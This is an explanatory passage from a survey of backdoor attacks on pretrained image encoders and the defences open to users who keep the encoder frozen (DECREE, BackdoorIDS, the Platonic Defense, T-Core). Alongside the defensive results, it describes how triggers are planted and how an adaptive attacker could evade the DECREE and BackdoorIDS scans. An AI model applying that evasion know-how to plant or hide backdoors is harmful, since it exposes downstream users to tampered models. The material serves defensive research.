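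Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, reach a more favourable conclusion about LoRA in the same setting. LoRA computes its change to a layer's output as BAx, where x is the layer's input and A and B are the two small matrices. If A has 8 rows and x has 768 entries, Ax depends on at most 8 directions of x at any one time. A trigger that mostly changes x in other directions has little effect on the learned update.

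The proof assumes an extremely wide network, in which training barely changes how the model responds to each example. In the experiments, LoRA also resisted backdoors in the training data better than full fine-tuning did, but it was more vulnerable to untargeted poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the data just to make the classifier worse.

The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different attacks. Limiting the user's training can stop an attack that poisons the data, since training has to create the response to the trigger. If the encoder is poisoned instead, the response already exists, and limiting the training helps to preserve it. The advice to train fewer parameters would therefore be counterproductive for a company that trusts its own labelled emails but not the encoder it downloaded.

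## What a user who keeps the encoder frozen can do

The traffic-sign company may have too few photographs to fine-tune its encoder, or several heads that need the features unchanged. It can still scan the encoder before using it, screen or repair its inputs, or retrain a small part of it. Most backdoor defences don't help here, because researchers designed them for people who train the whole network.

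### Why the usual defences don't fit

Many defences look for poisoned examples in the user's training data, which doesn't help if only the encoder is poisoned. Even when the attacker has poisoned both, these methods do badly if the user can train only the head. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested one that finds suspiciously easy examples and makes the network unlearn them. With the *BadEncoder* trigger in both the encoder and the data, the defence's mildest setting cut accuracy on traffic signs from 78.1% to 44.7% and left the attack success rate at 98.3%.

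Methods that repair a finished model usually fine-tune all of it or, like Feature Shift Tuning, need the old head. One exception needs no data and removes the channels whose weights could most amplify a change in the input, on the theory that triggers work through them. But when Zhang and colleagues varied how many channels it removed from backdoored encoders, accuracy and attack success rate fell almost together. These channels tended to respond most to the trigger in an ordinary *BadNets* classifier, but there was no clear link in an encoder carrying DRUPE, a later attack that makes triggered features harder to distinguish from clean ones.

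Other defences work backwards from the output labels. For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign that label to its inputs, and treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. A bare encoder has no labels, so the Latent Backdoor paper tests Neural Cleanse on the user's finished face classifier, where it recovers a pattern quite different from the real trigger. The paper suggests that a search running all the way from input to label can't detect a manipulation that ends at an intermediate layer.

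Neural Cleanse sometimes detects attacks on features. Feng and colleagues attached three classifier heads to one backdoored encoder whose reference input was a house-number "one". Neural Cleanse gave the house-number classifier an anomaly score of 2.18, the everyday-object classifier 1.23, and the traffic-sign classifier 1.49. A score above 2 indicates a backdoor. A second scanner, ABS, also caught only the house-number classifier. A company using the traffic-sign classifier could therefore scan it, find nothing, and still have a backdoored encoder.

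The Latent Backdoor paper also tested blurring every input, which leaves the encoder unchanged. Blurring enough to bring the attack success rate below 20% cut clean accuracy on faces from about 92% to below 65%.

### Scanning the encoder for a small trigger

DECREE, the method Feng and colleagues propose, scans the encoder directly and needs only some unlabelled images. It relies on how similar the features of images containing a trigger are to one another. Across 1,024 images, adding a trigger raised the average cosine similarity between features from 0.22 to 0.29 on a clean encoder, and from 0.24 to 0.99 on a backdoored one.

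DECREE searches for a pattern t and a mask m, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

DECREE searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to different images, keeps the average similarity between their features above 0.99. Any encoder will give near-identical features if the pattern covers enough of the image, but a backdoored one should need a much smaller pattern. DECREE divides the size of the pattern it finds by the largest possible size and flags the encoder if the result is below 0.1.

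In tests on 444 image encoders, DECREE caught 330 of the 333 backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 2 of the 111 clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds for small encoders. DECREE also worked with images from a different dataset than the encoder's pretraining data, and 50 images were enough in one test. However, most of the backdoored encoders carried *BadEncoder*'s white square, and Feng and colleagues kept only those with an ASR of at least 99%. The other backdoored encoders used a text caption as the target, and all three misses were among them.

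DECREE did less well on other attacks. It detected CorruptEncoder with a score of about 0.08 but missed CTRL, whose faint pattern covers the whole image, at about 0.23. INACTIVE and TransTroj also spread their triggers over the whole image, so DECREE would probably do poorly on them too. DECREE also missed SSL-Backdoor, although that encoder's attack success rate was below 10%.

Feng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows about DECREE and adds a loss that makes triggered features less alike. The table gives averages over ten encoders, with "truck" as the target.

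| Weight on the extra loss | Clean accuracy | ASR | DECREE's score | Below the 0.1 threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 | Yes |
| 1 | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 | No |
| 2 | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 | No |

The paper concludes that evading DECREE while keeping a high attack success rate (ASR) is quite difficult, but its table is less reassuring. An ASR of 69.9% is still a serious attack when the baseline is about 10%, and a weight between 0.5 and 1 on the extra loss would probably have evaded the scan with a higher ASR. The extra loss is also cruder than it needs to be, since it pushes the features of triggered images apart in any direction. Images of real trucks get the same label without having near-identical features, so a more careful attacker might spread the triggered features across the region that heads label "truck".

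### Watching the features as patches disappear

A user can screen each image as it arrives without first deciding whether the encoder has a backdoor. The method in *BackdoorIDS* needs only the encoder and the image. It divides the image into 256 patches and masks them one at a time in random order, stopping after about three quarters of them. The encoder then produces a feature vector for each of the nearly 200 masked versions.

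The features of a clean image should drift gradually as patches disappear. With a triggered image, they should hardly move while the trigger still works, then jump once the mask has covered enough of it. To find such a jump, the method averages the cosine distances between the first five feature vectors and multiplies the result by a constant s:

radius = s · (average distance among the first five)

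DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups feature vectors that lie within this radius of one another. The method rejects the image if there is more than one cluster. Suppose s is 5 and the first five vectors of a triggered image are 0.002 apart on average. The radius is then 0.01, so a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two clusters. A clean image whose early vectors are 0.03 apart gets a radius of 0.15, and its vectors drift steadily enough to stay in one cluster.

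The table gives results for four backdoored encoders when 5% of the test images carry a trigger. BadCLIP attacks CLIP using an optimised patch. Clean accuracy after screening counts every rejected clean image as an error.

| Attack and encoder | Triggered images rejected | Clean images rejected | ASR before and after | Clean accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEncoder*, ResNet-18 | 95.8% | 17.4% | 99.5%, 4.5% | 79.1%, 65.7% |
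| DRUPE, ResNet-34 | 82.8% | 19.2% | 83.1%, 7.6% | 75.0%, 56.0% |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 93.1% | 28.4% | 99.6%, 6.9% | 57.5%, 42.5% |
| BadCLIP, vision transformer | 95.8% | 25.8% | 100%, 4.1% | 61.4%, 46.9% |

The DRUPE test is the closest to the company's situation because it used a head trained on clean traffic signs. The screening would reject nearly one clean sign in five, which is hard to accept in a moving car. It might suit a system that can pass doubtful images to a person, but most of the images that person reviewed would be false alarms. In the *BadEncoder* test, roughly 4,300 of the 5,500 rejected images were clean. If fewer than 5% of images contained triggers, clean images would make up an even larger share of those rejected.

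The lower detection rate for DRUPE matters less than it seems to, because the trigger often failed on the images that the screening missed. Only 49% of those images received the target label, compared with 90% of the triggered images it caught.

Larger patches reduce the false alarms. With 64 patches instead of 256, the method rejected 6.7% of clean images on the CLIP transformer, down from 25.8%, but it caught only 86.4% of triggered images. Heavy JPEG compression (quality below 40) made detection fail on the same encoder.

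*BackdoorIDS* reports no test against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could train the encoder on partly masked triggers, so that the features return gradually to those of a clean image instead of jumping. This might lower the ASR somewhat, as it did with DECREE, but the size of the drop can't be known without testing.

### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

A user could correct the features of suspicious images instead of rejecting the images. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) does this using other encoders that the user trusts. It builds on the observation that large encoders tend to represent the same images as similar, even when different groups train them on different data. If a backdoored encoder represents a ship image containing the trigger as a truck, while two trusted encoders represent it as a ship, the mismatch is evidence of tampering.

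To measure disagreement, they train a small network on clean images. It takes the features from the suspect encoder and from K reference encoders, and turns them into comparable vectors h_s and h_1 to h_K. The score, which they call an energy, is

E = −α · (average over k of cos(h_s, h_k)) − β

where α and β are learned constants. Training lowers E when all the features come from the same image and raises it when the suspect encoder's features come from a different one. A high score then marks an image as suspicious.

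A second version of the network repairs the features. During training, it learns to restore clean features from noisy copies, using the references. In use, it adjusts the suspect encoder's features step by step to better fit the references, then passes them to the head.

Chen and colleagues tested this defence on ImageNet against seven attacks on a vision transformer, using linear heads. They used DINOv2 and the image-text encoder SigLIP2 as references. On average, the attack success rate fell from 99.18% to 3.43%, and accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%. Clean accuracy was 77.47%, slightly higher than without the defence, so this approach is far less disruptive than rejecting a fifth of clean images.

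They also prove that, for an ideal score, the average gap between mismatched and matched features is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the references, a measure of how much the features of one reveal about those of the others. But the proof covers features from randomly mismatched images, and an attacker chooses the mismatch deliberately. A trigger that turns one triangular warning sign into another would produce a much smaller disagreement than one that turns a ship into a truck.

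In another test, the attacker knew about the defence and could corrupt any of its four references. With none corrupted, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% and accuracy on triggered images was 62.5%. Corrupting any one reference except SigLIP2 left the ASR at 0%. Corrupting SigLIP2 raised it to 25.7% and roughly halved accuracy on both clean and triggered images. With two references corrupted, the ASR ranged from 0% to 78.2% depending on which two, and with all four it was 100%. The main experiments used only two references, one of them SigLIP2, so corrupting SigLIP2 would probably do more damage there.

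A user with two trustworthy encoders could instead train a head on one of them and discard the suspect encoder. The defence makes more sense when the suspect encoder can do something the references can't, such as recognise features in a specialised kind of medical scan. But the references may then be less useful for checking its output. The ImageNet experiments don't show whether this is the case, because all of these encoders do well on ImageNet.

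### Retraining a tenth of the encoder

Zhang and colleagues designed the T-Core method for users who can train only a few layers and trust neither the encoder nor their own data. It begins by choosing the most typical 1% of examples in each class. These examples must belong to their class's largest cluster at several layers of the network and keep many of the same neighbours from layer to layer. In 212 of 225 test settings, none of the chosen examples was poisoned.

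T-Core then enlarges the trusted set. It trains the head on the remaining data and on deliberately mislabelled copies of the trusted examples, which makes the head worse at classifying clean images. The examples with the highest loss afterwards are almost all clean, so T-Core adds them to the set.

The next step is to find trustworthy channels in the encoder. T-Core changes only the normalisation layers to make the classifier worse on the whole dataset. It then keeps those changes fixed and learns a mask that restores accuracy on the trusted examples, with a value between 0 and 1 for each channel. Channels with high values evidently help with the clean task. T-Core keeps the original weights of about 90% of the channels, resets the rest to random values, and trains those together with a new head.

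This makes it a form of partial unfreezing, with the trainable weights spread through the network instead of concentrated in the last layers. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that removes the untrusted channels and trains only the head. The tests below used backdoored encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 and clean user data. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

| Attack and task | No defence | Channels removed, head trained | Channels reset and trained with the head |
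|---|---|---|---|
| *BadEncoder*, traffic signs | 80.8%, 99.6% | 63.7%, 1.1% | 90.1%, 0.4% |
| *BadEncoder*, everyday objects | 76.6%, 98.5% | 64.5%, 0.0% | 76.3%, 0.9% |
| *BadEncoder*, house numbers | 65.4%, 97.6% | 64.6%, 3.5% | 92.2%, 2.8% |
| DRUPE, traffic signs | 76.4%, 98.1% | 63.5%, 2.3% | 90.8%, 0.0% |

Both versions nearly eliminate the attack, but removing channels lowers the traffic-sign classifier's accuracy by 17 percentage points, while retraining them raises it above its original level. The improvement presumably comes from adapting the encoder to road signs, which ordinary fine-tuning does too. In these tests, Zhang and colleagues compared T-Core with a method that distils the encoder into a new one, not with ordinary fine-tuning, so it isn't clear whether choosing the channels carefully works any better than resetting a random tenth of them.

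T-Core also kept the ASR below 10% when the attacker put the same trigger in the encoder and in the user's data. It may need more memory than one would expect from the number of trained weights, because gradients must still pass back through later layers to reach the early ones.

### The costs compared with unfreezing

| Option | What the user needs | Computing cost | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
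| DECREE | Unlabelled images, perhaps as few as 50 | Under a minute, once, for a small encoder | Unchanged |
| BackdoorIDS | Nothing extra | Nearly 200 encoder runs per image | 13 to 19 points lower |
| Platonic Defense | Trusted encoders and clean images | Training a repair network, then running it and the references on every image | About the same |
| T-Core, channels retrained | Labelled data for the task | Several rounds of training on up to a tenth of the encoder | From 13 points lower to 33 higher |
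| Full fine-tuning | Enough labelled data to avoid overfitting | Training every weight | Often higher, but sometimes lower on unfamiliar images |

Keeping the encoder frozen saves little time when the encoder is small and labelled data is plentiful. A DECREE scan takes about as long as the single pass of full fine-tuning that almost disabled BadEncoder in Sha and colleagues' experiments. But TransTroj survives fine-tuning and would probably go undetected by DECREE too, so a user who does both could still have a backdoored encoder.

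When an encoder has billions of weights and serves many heads, resetting a tenth of its channels for one task would disturb the other heads, just as fine-tuning would. BackdoorIDS leaves the encoder unchanged but multiplies the heaviest part of the computation almost 200 times. The Platonic Defense adds a fixed amount of computation per image and corrects the features before they reach any head. One repair network might therefore serve all the heads, though Chen and colleagues tested it on one task at a time.

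The traffic-sign company could reasonably start with DECREE, since it takes little compute and rarely flags a clean encoder. If DECREE flags the encoder, the company has good reason to download a different one. If it doesn't, the company has mostly ruled out small, conspicuous triggers planted by someone who wasn't trying to evade the scan.
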